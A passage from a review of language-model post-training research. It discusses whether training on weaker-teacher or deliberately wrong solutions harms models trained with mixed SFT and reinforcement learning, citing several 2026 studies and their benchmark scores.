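The weaker teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which writes more like the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues trained on tool use. When it replaced DeepSeek-R1, the score of CHORD with a falling weight rose from 77.6 to 78.1, and the two-stage recipe's score rose from 76.1 to 77.7. The score of CHORD with token weights fell from 78.5 to 78.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a weaker teacher with a familiar style can be more useful than a stronger one with an unfamiliar style. The differences are small, and the teachers differed in both style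 and skill, so the test can't show how much harm the weaker teacher's errors did.

Better tests of training on wrong solutions come from studies that run SFT and reinforcement learning in separate stages. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) corrupted between 10% and 100% of the SFT data before reinforcement learning. It varied the reasoning and the final answer separately, so some solutions had faulty reasoning followed by the right answer. With six types of error in two positions, this made 361 SFT models. Its conclusion was that reinforcement learning unlearns the corrupted reasoning, but reinforcement learning began only after SFT had ended. A mixed loss would keep pulling the model back towards the errors during reinforcement learning.

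Reinforcement learning doesn't always undo the harm from training on wrong solutions. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) first trained a model on varied solutions that all ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, this model scored lower on all six benchmarks than a model that had skipped the first stage, and adding more varieties of wrong solution didn't help. Varied solutions improved reinforcement learning only when they led to correct answers.

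By contrast, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that some wrong solutions did little harm. It used SFT to train a student on answers, including wrong ones, from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with correct ones changed the average score only from 43.7 to 43.4. The paper attributes this to partly correct reasoning in most of the wrong answers.

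The mix of data could explain the difference. In the mid-training experiment every solution was wrong, while the student in the other study also saw many correct ones. A student may also learn more from a capable model's near miss than from a solution written to end in a wrong answer. If so, LUFFY would lose some of that benefit because it assigns a single advantage to the whole solution, which penalizes the good steps along with the bad one.
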